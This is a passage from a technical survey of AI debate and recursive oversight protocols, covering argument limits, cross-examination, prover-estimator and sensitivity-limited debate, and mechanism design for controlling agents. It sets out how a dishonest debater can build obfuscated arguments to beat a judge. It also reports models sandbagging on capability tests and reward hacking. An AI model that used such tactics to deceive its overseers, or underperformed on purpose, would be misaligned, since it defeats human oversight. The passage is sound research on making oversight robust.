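| Both present one fact at the same time | Debater 2 wins if its fact is next to debater 1's, with the facts arranged in a circle | 5 |
| Debater 1 presents one fact, then debater 2 replies with one | A list of winning replies | 3 |

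With one speaker, accepting any two facts would lead to ten mistakes, one for each state in which exactly two facts support the speaker. Requiring the two facts to come from the same group reduces this to four. When both debaters speak at once, neither can choose its fact in response to the other's. In ten of the states where the facts split three to two, each side wins half the time, which adds up to five mistakes.

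The sequential debate does best, with this list of replies:

| Debater 1 presents | Debater 2 wins by replying with |
|---|---|
| fact 1 | fact 2 |
| fact 2 | fact 3 or 5 |
| fact 3 | fact 4 |
| fact 4 | fact 2 or 5 |
| fact 5 | fact 1 or 4 |

Suppose facts 2, 3 and 5 support debater 1, and facts 1 and 4 support debater 2. If debater 1 opens with fact 3, debater 2 replies with fact 4 and wins. If debater 1 opens with fact 5, debater 2 wins by replying with either fact 1 or fact 4. But only fact 3 or 5 would defeat fact 2, and debater 2 has neither. Debater 1 therefore opens with fact 2 and wins, which is the right verdict.

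### Why the same reply can win or lose

Fact 4 defeats fact 3 but not fact 2, although all the facts carry equal weight and none is evidence about another. This is because an opening argument implies more than the fact it proves. Opening with fact 2 amounts to claiming that facts 2, 3 and 5 all support debater 1. Debater 2 can refute that claim by proving that fact 3 or 5 supports debater 2, but fact 4 has no bearing on it.

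The same reading explains why the best rule makes three mistakes. There are ten possible majorities of three facts but only five opening arguments, so the rule can't give each majority its own opening. Instead, two openings claim only a pair of facts, either 1 and 2 or 3 and 4. Each pair belongs to three majorities, so these two openings cover six majorities, and the other three openings cover one each. The one majority left out is facts 1, 3 and 5, so debater 1 wrongly loses with those facts. The other two mistakes occur when debater 1 has only facts 1 and 2, or only facts 3 and 4, and wrongly wins.

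Glazer and Rubinstein prove that under any best rule, there are pairs of facts in which neither fact defeats the other, though one might expect a sensible rule to make exactly one of them a winning reply to the other. A best rule has at most eight winning replies, while five facts form ten pairs. In the table, for example, neither fact 1 nor fact 3 defeats the other.

People also seem to judge a reply by the argument it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people to imagine arguing that one television channel was better than another, using an expert's reports on each weekday. The opponent had cited Tuesday's report, and the reports for Wednesday and Thursday both favoured the respondent's channel. About 69% thought Wednesday's report would make the better reply. Citing Thursday's instead might look like an admission that Wednesday's favoured the opponent.

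However, the best rule in the table is hard to put into ordinary words. Suppose the five facts concern Bangkok, Manila, Cairo, Brussels and Mexico City, and the rule may refer only to whether a city is in the Far East. The best sequential rule then makes seven mistakes, while a rule that requires a single speaker to present two cities from the same group still makes only four. A debate can therefore be worse than a single speaker if the judge needs a simple rule.

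### Who would break the limit

Glazer and Rubinstein do not ask whether their limit is tight, but their counts are enough to work it out. Suppose that without the limit, a debater who presented three facts would win, and any other long argument would count only for its first fact. Under the sequential rule, somebody would gain by breaking the limit in exactly the three states with mistakes. For example, with facts 1, 3 and 5, debater 1 would present all three. When debater 1 has only facts 1 and 2, debater 2 would present the other three. In the remaining 29 states, the side with the majority already wins and the other side can't prove a majority. The limit is therefore a blocking restriction, justified by the listener's limited capacity.

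With one speaker, the limit on the number of facts is harmless. Any three of the speaker's facts include two from the same group, so a speaker with a majority never needs to present a third. All four mistakes favour the speaker, and the opponent would correct them if it could speak, so they are caused by the restriction that silences the opponent.

These counts assume that the listener follows a fixed rule. If the listener is instead a player who chooses the more likely outcome after hearing the debate, the three-mistake rule can still be part of an equilibrium. For example, when debater 2 answers fact 1 with fact 3, the listener infers that fact 2 supports debater 1, because debater 2 would otherwise have used it. Debater 1 therefore has the majority with probability three quarters, so the listener does best by following the rule.

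But the same limit also permits an equilibrium with seven mistakes, in which debater 1 presents the first fact in its favour and debater 2 replies with the next fact, in numerical order, that supports debater 2. If only facts 1 and 2 support debater 1, the debate consists of fact 1 and then fact 3. The listener correctly infers that fact 2 supports debater 1, and wrongly decides for debater 1. A designer who limits the number of arguments therefore also needs to settle how the judge will interpret them.

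### Arguments a listener should refuse

A speaker who may present only part of the evidence will choose the most favourable part. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) describes a speaker who has scores on two tasks, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and who deserves acceptance if they add up to at least 1. The speaker may show only one score. A listener who accepts any score of at least z, where z is one half or more, rejects a deserving speaker with probability (2z − 1)²/2 and accepts an undeserving one with probability (1 − z)². The total probability of error is a quarter when z is one half and falls to its minimum, one sixth, when z is two thirds.

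The listener should therefore reject a speaker who shows a score of 0.6, even though it is above average. A speaker whose better score is 0.6 has another score between 0 and 0.6, and deserves acceptance only if that score is at least 0.4, which has a probability of one third. The limit is again a blocking restriction, because a speaker with two scores of 0.6 deserves acceptance and would gain by showing both.

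Glazer and Rubinstein prove a general lower bound on such errors, which they call the L-principle. It applies to a state in which the listener should accept and a set of states in which it should refuse. If every argument available in the first state is also available in at least one state in the set, the probabilities of error in all these states add up to at least 1. For example, a speaker may have facts 1, 2 and 3 in its favor but be allowed to present only two. Any pair it presents is also available to a speaker who has only that pair. The listener must either wrongly refuse the speaker who has all three facts or wrongly accept one who has only two, because the first speaker cannot present the third fact that would distinguish them.

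The listener may also be able to check one fact. In an example from *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), the speaker deserves acceptance if at least two of three facts are favourable. The best rule without randomising gives the wrong verdict in two of the eight possible states. The listener does better by asking the speaker to name two favourable facts and checking one at random. Every deserving speaker passes, and a speaker with only one favourable fact passes half the time, so the expected number of mistakes across the eight states falls to one and a half. In the 2006 model, by contrast, the speaker chooses what to show, and randomising the verdict doesn't help.

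In both models, the listener would still want to follow the best rule after hearing the speaker, but this depends on the speaker caring only about acceptance. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) finds that when a speaker wants both to inform and to persuade, even a small desire to persuade can cause large losses if the listener cannot commit to a rule. The best rule can also be hard to find. *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence* (2020) cites Itai Sher's proof that the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently.

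### How long a debate has to be

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, each debater reveals N features of the world. If the question depends on at most N features, both debaters do best by answering correctly. A debater whose opponent will reveal all of those features gains nothing from being allowed to reveal more. But if the question depends on N + 1 features, the error can reach its maximum in the worst case and one half on average.

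Suppose a program is safe only if all four of its modules are safe, and each debater may reveal the state of three. All four are in fact safe. One debater can reveal three of them, but the other can avoid revealing the fourth by talking about something irrelevant. If the judge initially gives each module a probability p of being safe, independently of the others, its final estimate that the program is safe is p. Both debaters therefore do best to answer p instead of the correct answer, 1. If p is close to zero, their answer is off by almost 1.

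A debater's payoff is the opponent's distance from the judge's estimate minus its own. If both answer p, each gets zero. A debater who broke the limit could answer 1, reveal all four modules and get 1 − p, which is the opponent's error. More generally, if a question depends on finitely many features, a debater who could reveal them all would gain at least the opponent's error. The length limit is therefore a blocking restriction whenever equilibrium play in such a debate leads to a wrong answer.

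Short debates can also be unstable. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of features equal 1, and the judge thinks 0 and 1 are equally likely for each. The judge's estimate stays at one half until the last relevant feature is revealed, and if neither debater can reveal them all, both answer one half. If the judge instead expects almost every feature to be 0, each newly revealed 1 reverses a confident opinion, so the last speaker has a large advantage. Kovařík and Carey suggest swapping the speaking order as a test, because a large effect on the payoffs indicates that the debate is probably inaccurate. But a small effect doesn't show that the debate is accurate. When the judge's estimate stays at one half, the order makes no difference, and the answer is always wrong by one half.

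A dishonest debater can also use up the honest debater's turns by revealing an unlikely problem that appears to defeat the honest answer. The honest debater then has to reveal an equally unlikely fix. Kovařík and Carey describe questions on which explaining away one such problem takes several turns. Giving both debaters more turns guarantees a correct answer only once either debater can cover every relevant feature, including all the problems and their fixes.

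### When a short debate is good enough

Kovařík and Carey obtain better results when the features are independent pieces of evidence about a yes-or-no question. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, and each debater presents its strongest pieces, in any order, up to the limit. Suppose the odds start even. The debater arguing for "yes" has five pieces that each double the odds of "yes", and its opponent has one piece that divides them by eight. With all the evidence, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of "yes", or 80%. If each debater may present only one argument, the odds are 1 to 4, or 20%. A limit of three makes the odds even, and they favour "yes" only if the limit is at least four. A short debate therefore disadvantages a side with many modest arguments against a side with one strong argument.

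A limit that allows an accurate verdict can still be a blocking restriction. If each side has two equally strong pieces of evidence, a debate with one argument each gives the same odds as a debate with all the evidence. But either debater could move the judge in its favour by presenting its second piece while the opponent kept to the limit. The designer therefore has to enforce the limit on both debaters to keep the verdict accurate.

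Some debates can end early without enforcement. If the debaters present their strongest evidence first, no later piece will be stronger than an earlier one. Suppose the losing debater has two turns left and its last argument doubled the odds in its favour. Those two turns can at most quadruple the odds. If that would not change the winner, the judge can stop, and a debater who cares only about winning would gain nothing from its remaining turns.

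A short debate can also be nearly accurate if later details matter less. In another version, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each successive feature has at most half the influence of the one before. Kovařík and Carey show that a debater who divides its turns suitably among the features can keep the error to at most L(n + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹ after 1 + 2 + … + n turns, where L is a bound on how much the answer can vary. If L is 1, the error is at most 0.19 after ten turns and 0.006 after 55. No extra argument from the opponent could then move the judge's estimate by more than this maximum error, so the limit on arguments comes close to satisfying closure.

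Additional arguments can help real judges, but judges may also misunderstand them. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compares training with a single speech by one AI, with a reply from a second AI, and with both a reply and a rebuttal from the first. With a deliberately weakened judge, each extra turn made the judge's accuracy more stable during training and improved the trained system's answers. With the rebuttal, the results nearly matched those of a stronger judge without it. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes some debates about programming problems in which a judge reached the right verdict after the opening statements and then reversed it after the full debate. The judge tended to invent counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and overruled two debaters who were both right. The paper selected these debates because the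 verdict had changed, so they don't show how often longer debates do harm.

### Limiting what the judge has to check

The listener in Glazer and Rubinstein's five-fact debate makes no mistakes if the first debater may make claims without proving them. Debater 1 names three facts that it claims support its side, and debater 2 wins only if it can prove that one of them supports debater 2's side. The debater with most of the facts on its side always wins, and the listener examines at most one proof. Neither debater would gain by proving more, so this limit on proofs is tight, unlike the limit of two proven arguments.

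Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, apply a similar idea to computations. They count the bits a judge has to read and don't limit the length of the debate. Suppose the debaters dispute the output of a circuit with about a million logic gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's 20-bit pointer, the gate's value and its two inputs, and these 23 bits are enough to decide the debate correctly. Limiting the judge's reading therefore doesn't hinder an honest debater, whereas a limit on Alice's message would prevent her from setting out the computation.

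The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds a faulty gate if there is one. With less computing power, Bob could miss the fault in an obfuscated argument, and a judge who reads only where Bob points would miss it too.

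## Rules that forbid certain arguments in AI debate

Several protocols restrict how debaters may argue, to stop obfuscated arguments from winning. But honest debaters sometimes need the kinds of argument these rules restrict.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems with people as debaters and judges. Dishonest debaters could often construct obfuscated arguments without knowing which steps were wrong. The honest debater could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

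Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that, as far as either debater can tell, is as likely to be true as false. She then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. If A is true, her "if" claim is false. If A is false, her first claim is false, but the "if" claim counts as true, because logicians treat an "if" statement with a false condition as true. Bob knows that exactly one of the two claims is false but cannot tell which. Alice then defends each claim the same way, with a new uncertain statement each time. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

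If Bob challenges a claim at random, he catches Alice's lie with probability 1/1,024. An honest argument for a true answer would never lose, so lying lowers Alice's chance of winning by less than 0.001. Her lie can therefore be part of a 0.001-equilibrium, though not of an exact one. A safety case like that of Buhl and colleagues, which requires few errors in every approximate equilibrium, would need training to get closer to equilibrium than 0.001.

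An outright ban on obfuscated arguments would need a judge who can recognise them, which sometimes seems possible. For example, a dishonest debater might argue that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored, has no prime factors because it has none below some number X and none above X. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust such arguments, since searching for factors is plainly harder than checking a proof that a primality test works. But they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and these looked much like honest arguments.

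Judges also can't identify the false arguments by their length. For comparison, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of each of two honest arguments. Each already contained about 30 claims, and an error in any one of many of these could have undermined the conclusion. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to side with the honest debater. A dishonest opponent can also claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. The sound argument differs from an obfuscated one only in that all of its steps survive checking, rather than almost all.

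Since the judge cannot identify false arguments directly, a workable rule has to forbid something that the judge can check without knowing the truth.

### Cross-examination

Barnes and Christiano had already introduced a rule of this kind to deal with ambiguity. A debater can make a vague statement and settle its meaning later, after learning which part of the argument the opponent has challenged. Suppose a contract requires 99 in 100 requests to a web service to take under a second, but only nine in ten do. Alice argues that the service meets its contract because a typical request takes under a second and the contract asks only that typical requests do so. If Bob disputes the speed of the service, Alice says that "typical" means the median request, and if he disputes the terms of the contract, she says that it means 99 requests in 100. Each defence works if the judge looks only at the disputed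 claim.

Under cross-examination, the system saves a copy of Alice when she makes her statement. Bob may question the copy later, and the copy doesn't know which part of the argument the debate has moved on to. Bob disputes the terms of the contract if the copy says that "typical" means the median, and the speed if it says 99 in 100. If Alice later gives a different meaning, Bob can quote the contradiction to the judge. Debaters may still say anything, but they can no longer choose a meaning to suit the challenge.

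This rule isn't tight. In a two-player zero-sum debate, a tight restriction cannot change either side's chance of winning. But when Bob may ask what Alice meant, she wins if her answer may depend on his challenge and loses if it may not. She would gain by telling the copy that answers for her what Bob had challenged, so the designer has to keep the copy isolated. This is easy with software but harder with people. In one version of the human experiments, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement answered in the debater's place.

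For debaters with unlimited computing power, Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination extends what optimal play can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can have exponentially long proofs. But cross-examination doesn't prevent obfuscation, because an obfuscated argument can be consistent, and a copy of Alice can't reveal a flaw that Alice doesn't know how to find. Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, roughly those with a proof short enough for the debaters to write down.

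When a random draw decided which debater could choose the next topic, a dishonest debater could also evade scrutiny by returning to the same question, so that the debate never reached a claim the judge understood. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by deducting a small part of a debater's score each time it chose a topic. A ban on repetition would require someone to decide whether a reworded question was new, a difficulty Kovařík and Carey noted with bans on rephrasing. The penalty avoids this problem but changes the payoffs, so the theory of simplified mechanisms doesn't cover the equilibria it might add.

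### Writing out the whole argument

If a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could write down, the rules can require the debaters to write their arguments down. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes this approach. An argument must set out every step in a form that a person could judge directly. The paper treats human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how it reached the answers. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned in training, and only the judge's own questions take up human time.

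This removes the dishonest argument about RSA-2048. Alice would have to write out something like 10³⁰⁸ divisions to show by search that the number has no factors. The honest side can write out a run of a primality test. More generally, if Alice can write out an argument, Bob can check it step by step, and she loses once he points to a false step. The judge consults a person only a fixed number of times, however long the argument is. In the paper's example of a legal contract, a human rater would see a few sentences rather than the whole document.

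The guarantee is that an honest Alice wins with probability at least c against any opponent if the claim is true, and that any Alice wins with probability at most s against an honest Bob if it is false. The threshold c is above one half and s is below it, and both bounds hold even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. When human judgments never vary, c is 1 and s is 0, so honesty is a dominant strategy for whichever debater is right. The value of the game is then a certain win for that debater. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, so every equilibrium gives the right verdict.

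When judgments vary, the honest side is only more likely than not to win a debate, but repeating the debate and taking the majority result improves its chances. For example, a side with a two-thirds chance of winning each debate wins the majority of 25 debates about 96% of the time.

Requiring debaters to write everything out is also a blocking restriction, since a liar would gain by leaving steps unwritten. The rule is easy to enforce because everyone can see a missing step. However, it gives up the brevity of recursive debate, so a programmer whose code was under debate would have to document how and why every piece worked. Barnes and Christiano add that an expert can often be justifiably 90% confident of an answer without being able to write an argument that would make a layperson equally confident. Debaters could not use such knowledge under this rule.

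### Estimating where the flaw might be

In earlier recursive debates, Bob had to name the false subclaim. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), the debate is still recursive, but Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice chooses where the debate goes next.

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim is true.
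2. Alice splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims that together settle it.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, about right or too high.
5. They repeat the last three steps with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence for it.

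No argument loses the debate immediately. Alice earns a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate. In each later round, the computer draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and calculates what they imply for the claim under discussion. If the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains the size of the difference multiplied by a factor that grows each round, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount. In the last round, the human's answer replaces the draw. Bob's score is the negative of Alice's.

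Suppose Alice defends a false claim that depends on ten subclaims all being true, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob gives the whole claim a probability of zero and says that exactly one subclaim is false, with each equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. She has also missed the opening reward.

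Bob needs to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims because separate probabilities would misstate what he knows. If the ten subclaims were independent and each had a 90% probability, all ten would be true about 35% of the time, but Bob is certain that at least one is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward close to what she should earn for her rate of correct answers, and who needs not much more computing power than she does. Their proof starts with a Bob who considers all combinations equally likely, then adjusts his probabilities whenever Alice could tell them from the truth. Only a limited number of adjustments are needed. Nobody could run this procedure, because it requires the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him. Bob's computation also grows exponentially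 with the number of subclaims per round, so that number has to stay small.

The guarantee is for a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other replies as well as possible. Alice leads because Bob's strategy in the proof depends on hers. In every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly, provided she has suitable arguments. The guarantee also covers approximate Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises over strategies. In such an equilibrium, Bob already replies well to Alice's strategy, and she would have even less reason to switch if he also replied well to any other strategy she chose.

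However, the approximation must be very close. Suppose the stability parameter ρ, explained below, is 4 and the debate has three rounds of splitting. To guarantee that fewer than 5% of answers are wrong, the theorem requires that neither player could gain more than about 0.00004 by changing strategy, when the last round alone can be worth up to 1. It also requires Alice to have a suitable argument for all but about 0.004% of questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against an opponent who has had time to adapt.

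A suitable argument has to be stable. Suppose each answer to a subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, and the errors may be correlated in any way. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the answer to the whole claim is then wrong with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all of 100 subclaims to be true is only 100-stable, because an error in one randomly chosen subclaim always makes the conclusion wrong, even though each subclaim has only a 1% chance of being wrong. The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which made its main theorem incorrect. The 2026 revision corrected the definition.

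Without stability, an honest Alice can lose most of her reward. Suppose she has a sound argument with 100 subclaims, the designer has set ρ to 4, and there is one round of splitting. If Bob is truthful, she earns 1/16, or about 0.06. But Bob can insist that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which. Alice then misses the opening reward and gains only 0.01 in the last round, when a subclaim that Bob rated at 99% turns out to be true. The protocol can't forbid Bob to play this way, because an honest Bob defeats obfuscated arguments the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some sound arguments so that it can reject false ones.

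Prover-estimator debate changes both the players' roles and their rewards, so it isn't a simplified mechanism. No larger game has the same outcomes, so it can't be tested for tightness. Prover-estimator debate discourages unstable arguments by giving low rewards for them, whereas a later protocol forbids them.

### Arguments that lose for being too sensitive

In the protocol of *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice again splits a claim into subclaims, and this time she answers each one herself. The players agree beforehand on a rule for combining the answers, such as "the claim is true if most of the subclaims are". Alice loses at once if her subclaims do not settle the claim under that rule, if her answers, combined, do not give her answer to the original claim, or if a few errors in the subclaim answers could too easily overturn that answer.

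Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures how easily errors could do this. Call a set of Alice's answers a sensitive block if reversing all of them together would reverse the answer to the whole claim. Give each answer i a weight tᵢ of zero or more, so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. Then ρ is the smallest possible total weight:

ρ = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

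If a claim needs all 20 of its subclaims to be true and Alice says they all are, each answer is a sensitive block by itself, so every answer needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 20. If the claim needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true and Alice says two thirds are, a sensitive block has to include about a sixth of all the answers, so the weights can be much smaller and ρ is about 4.

An argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ at the true answers exactly when it is ρ-stable in the sense of prover-estimator debate. The new protocol instead measures sensitivity at the answers Alice states, so Bob can check it without knowing which answers are true. In general this check may take a lot of computation, because the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, but it is simple for a majority vote.

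If Alice's argument passes the check, Bob chooses the next subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Suppose her answer to the current claim is false. Reversing her false answers to the subclaims would make every answer true and so reverse the conclusion. Her false answers therefore form a sensitive block, and their weights add up to at least 1. Since the total weight is at most ρ, Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at each level, so after d levels a person judges a false answer, and Alice loses, with probability at least ρ⁻ᵈ.

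With a limit of 4 and three levels, Bob catches a false answer at least once in 64 debates on average. Running 293 debates on the same question would catch it with 99% probability. If each claim instead needed all of 99 subclaims to be true, reaching 99% would take more than four million debates. Bob doesn't need to know where the error is, so obfuscation doesn't help Alice.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is true for Alice when she has an honest argument within the limit, because she then always wins. It is approximately true for Bob if the debate is repeated enough times. In a single debate against an Alice who always hides her lie in the seventh subclaim, he would do better to pick the seventh than to choose at random. With many repetitions, choosing at random wins almost every time, so no other strategy can do much better.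 Unlike the estimator's strategy in prover-estimator debate, Bob's random choice doesn't depend on Alice's strategy, and its guarantee holds for each question separately, not just on average.

The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgment as a black box. Suppose an argument has d levels, every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and the final questions are all different. Any checker that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε, whatever the true answers are, must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ of those questions. With a sensitivity of 4, three levels and an error rate of 10%, this comes to 52 questions. The bound holds because, however the checker spreads its questions, there is always some set of answers that would reverse the conclusion but that it rarely asks about. If those answers were false, the checker would usually not notice.

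### The example of 99 papers

The paper illustrates sensitivity with a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Suppose only 49 do, Alice has to defend the claim anyway, and a person can check one paper. If she says that 50 papers support it, she has to lie about only one. Bob can't tell which one, so he picks one of the 50 at random and catches her with probability 1/50.

She would have to lie more often to claim a larger majority. A claim that k papers are supportive has sensitivity k/(k − 49), because a sensitive block must include at least k − 49 of those papers.

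| Papers she says support the claim | False statements | Sensitivity | Chance of catching her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 0.18 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 0.39 |

Under a limit of 4, she can't claim anything from 50 to 65. Her best permitted lie is 66, which makes at least 17 of her statements false. Bob catches her with probability 17/66, so her chance of winning falls from 0.98 to about 0.74.

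This restriction is not tight, because a tight one would have left Alice's chances unchanged. In the restricted game's equilibrium, Alice would gain about 0.24 by claiming 50 papers if the rule did not stop her. The rule helps the judge because it blocks a move that she would like to make. A dishonest debater has more use for such close claims than for anything else, so it would be a mistake to defend the rule by saying that debaters have no use for them.

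The rule is simple to enforce because the number of papers Alice claims is part of her argument. She can't hide that she has claimed 50, and she loses immediately under the protocol. By contrast, a ban on misrepresenting papers would require someone to read them. The agreed rule for combining answers is the weak point, because a person has to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim, and Alice would gain by getting an invalid split accepted.

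The restriction is tight, however, if Alice may choose which answer to defend and always has an honest argument within the limit. She can then guarantee a win by telling the truth, so in any equilibrium of the restricted game she already gets the highest possible payoff and would gain nothing from a forbidden argument. Bob has the same options with or without the restriction.

The limit is still useful in that case, because it reduces how much Alice can lie when training stops short of an exact equilibrium. Consider an ε-equilibrium of a single debate. Alice could win for certain by being honest, so she must already win with probability at least 1 − ε, and Bob wins with probability at most ε. If she gives a false answer with probability γ, Bob could win with probability at least γρ⁻ᵈ by choosing subclaims as the protocol prescribes. He can gain at most ε by switching to this strategy, so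 γρ⁻ᵈ is at most 2ε, and therefore

γ ≤ 2ερᵈ.

When ε is zero, Alice never lies, whatever the sensitivity. Suppose instead that ε is 0.001 and the debate has three levels. With a sensitivity of 4, she gives a false answer at most about 13% of the time. With a sensitivity of 50, the bound on that probability is 250, which rules out nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. So forbidding sensitive arguments removes approximate equilibria in which Alice often lies, even though she was already honest in the exact equilibria.

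### True claims that nobody can defend

All this assumes that there is an argument for the true answer within the limit, which is not always the case. Suppose the limit is 4 and 60 of the 99 papers support the claim. The claim is true, but an honest count has a sensitivity of about 5.5, so Alice loses immediately if she gives it. Under this limit, she can't honestly defend either answer by counting papers whenever between 34 and 65 of them support the claim.

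In such cases the rule can reward lying. If Alice says that 66 papers support the claim when only 60 do, six of her statements are false, and a single check catches her with probability 6/66, or about 9%. This is better for her than reporting 60 and certainly losing. Without the limit, she would have reported 60 and always won. The rule has therefore added an equilibrium in which she lies about the evidence for a true claim, and it is not tight here even though she may choose which answer to defend.

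If only 49 papers support the claim, the limit leaves her no honest option either. To give the right answer, that most papers do not support it, she has to say that 66 do not, when the true number is 50. Bob catches her with probability 16/66, compared with 17/66 if she gives the wrong answer. The right answer therefore lowers her chance of being caught by only about 0.015, compared with 0.02 without the limit. In close cases, the rule makes both answers risky without giving her more reason to choose the right one.

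A designer can raise the limit to permit more true claims, but Bob will then catch fewer lies. With a limit of 10, Alice may defend a majority of 55 papers, but a liar who makes that claim escapes a single check 89% of the time. The effect grows with depth. Over three levels, raising the limit from 4 to 10 reduces the guaranteed chance of catching a false answer from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) face the same obstacle in *How to Avoid Debate*, which seeks to do without the second debater because debate assumes two equally able systems, at least one of which is truthful. In some of their protocols, a single AI proves to a verifier that it carried out a computation correctly, and the verifier spot-checks the human judgments the computation used. This works if changing a small fraction of those judgments would not change the result. They cite a proof that no such method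 can work for all computations, because the verifier must check every judgment when the result depends on all of them.

Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy, such as asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, might make some tasks less sensitive. This protects against occasional human mistakes but doesn't help with a long proof. Suppose a proof has ten steps and the conclusion needs all of them, so ρ is 10. If five people judge each step, reversing three answers about any one step overturns the proof. Each of the 50 answers then needs a weight of one third, and ρ rises to about 17.

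A limit on sensitivity most clearly rules out mathematical proofs, since one bad step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having the debaters write mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The computer can check every step with little computation, so the proof's sensitivity no longer matters. Lean doesn't help with close calls that depend on human judgment, such as whether a contract is sound when a single bad clause would make it unsound. The lower bound shows that a judge who can ask only a few questions cannot reliably tell true claims of this kind from false ones. An overseer who uses the rule should therefore treat the question as still open when Alice loses because her argument is too sensitive.

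## Limits on actions and on the overseer's choices in recursive oversight

Debaters only make statements, so the rules of a debate restrict what they can say. AI agents that run code, manage inboxes or place trades also act on the world, and in recursive oversight another AI system may decide which actions to allow. A designer can then restrict the agent, the system that oversees it, or the human at the top of the oversight chain.

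*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) analyses restrictions on what agents may do. The designer in its model knows neither what an agent wants nor what it can do. The agent reports on itself, receives a recommendation, learns something about the world and then acts. Its reward can depend on both its report and its action, and the designer can forbid an action by setting the reward for it to minus infinity. The model therefore assumes that restrictions are enforced, since no agent would choose a forbidden action.

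### Abilities that an agent can hide but not fake

A report in this model can be anything the designer observes before deployment, such as a score on a capability test. A system that writes good code can fail a coding test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but a system that writes bad code can't pass it. A system can therefore imitate a less capable one but not a more capable one. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which language models did worse on tests when told that a high score would lead to restrictions.

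An agent's own abilities thus limit its messages, so the designer needs no rule to stop a weak system from claiming to be strong. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied agents whose available messages depend on their true characteristics, and worked out when the revelation principle still holds. According to this principle, if a mechanism produces an outcome in equilibrium, the designer can get the same outcome by asking agents for their private information and setting rewards that make honest answers an equilibrium. The designer then doesn't have to search through every possible set of messages.

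The principle can fail when agents can tell some lies but not others. Suppose systems have low, medium or high capability, and each can understate its level by at most one step. Every system wants internet access, but the designer wants only low and medium systems to have it. If the designer grants access to systems that report "medium", high systems will report "medium" and get it too. If the designer grants access only to systems that report "low", medium systems will report "low" and get it, but high systems won't because they can't report "low". The designer can therefore get the intended outcome only by using a rule that leads medium systems to lie.

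Bergemann and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any system that can pass for a medium one can also pass for anything a medium system can. High systems could then also report "low", and no mechanism could keep them out while letting medium systems in. Under this assumption, the revelation principle holds. Because the agent acts after reporting, the designer must also deter a system from understating its ability and then ignoring the recommendation meant for weaker systems.

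### Setting permitted actions after an evaluation

Delegation theory, which goes back to Holmström's *On The Theory of Delegation* (1984), is about limits on actions. A principal lets a better-informed but biased agent choose from a permitted set of actions. For example, a firm's owner may let a manager choose how much to invest, up to a limit.

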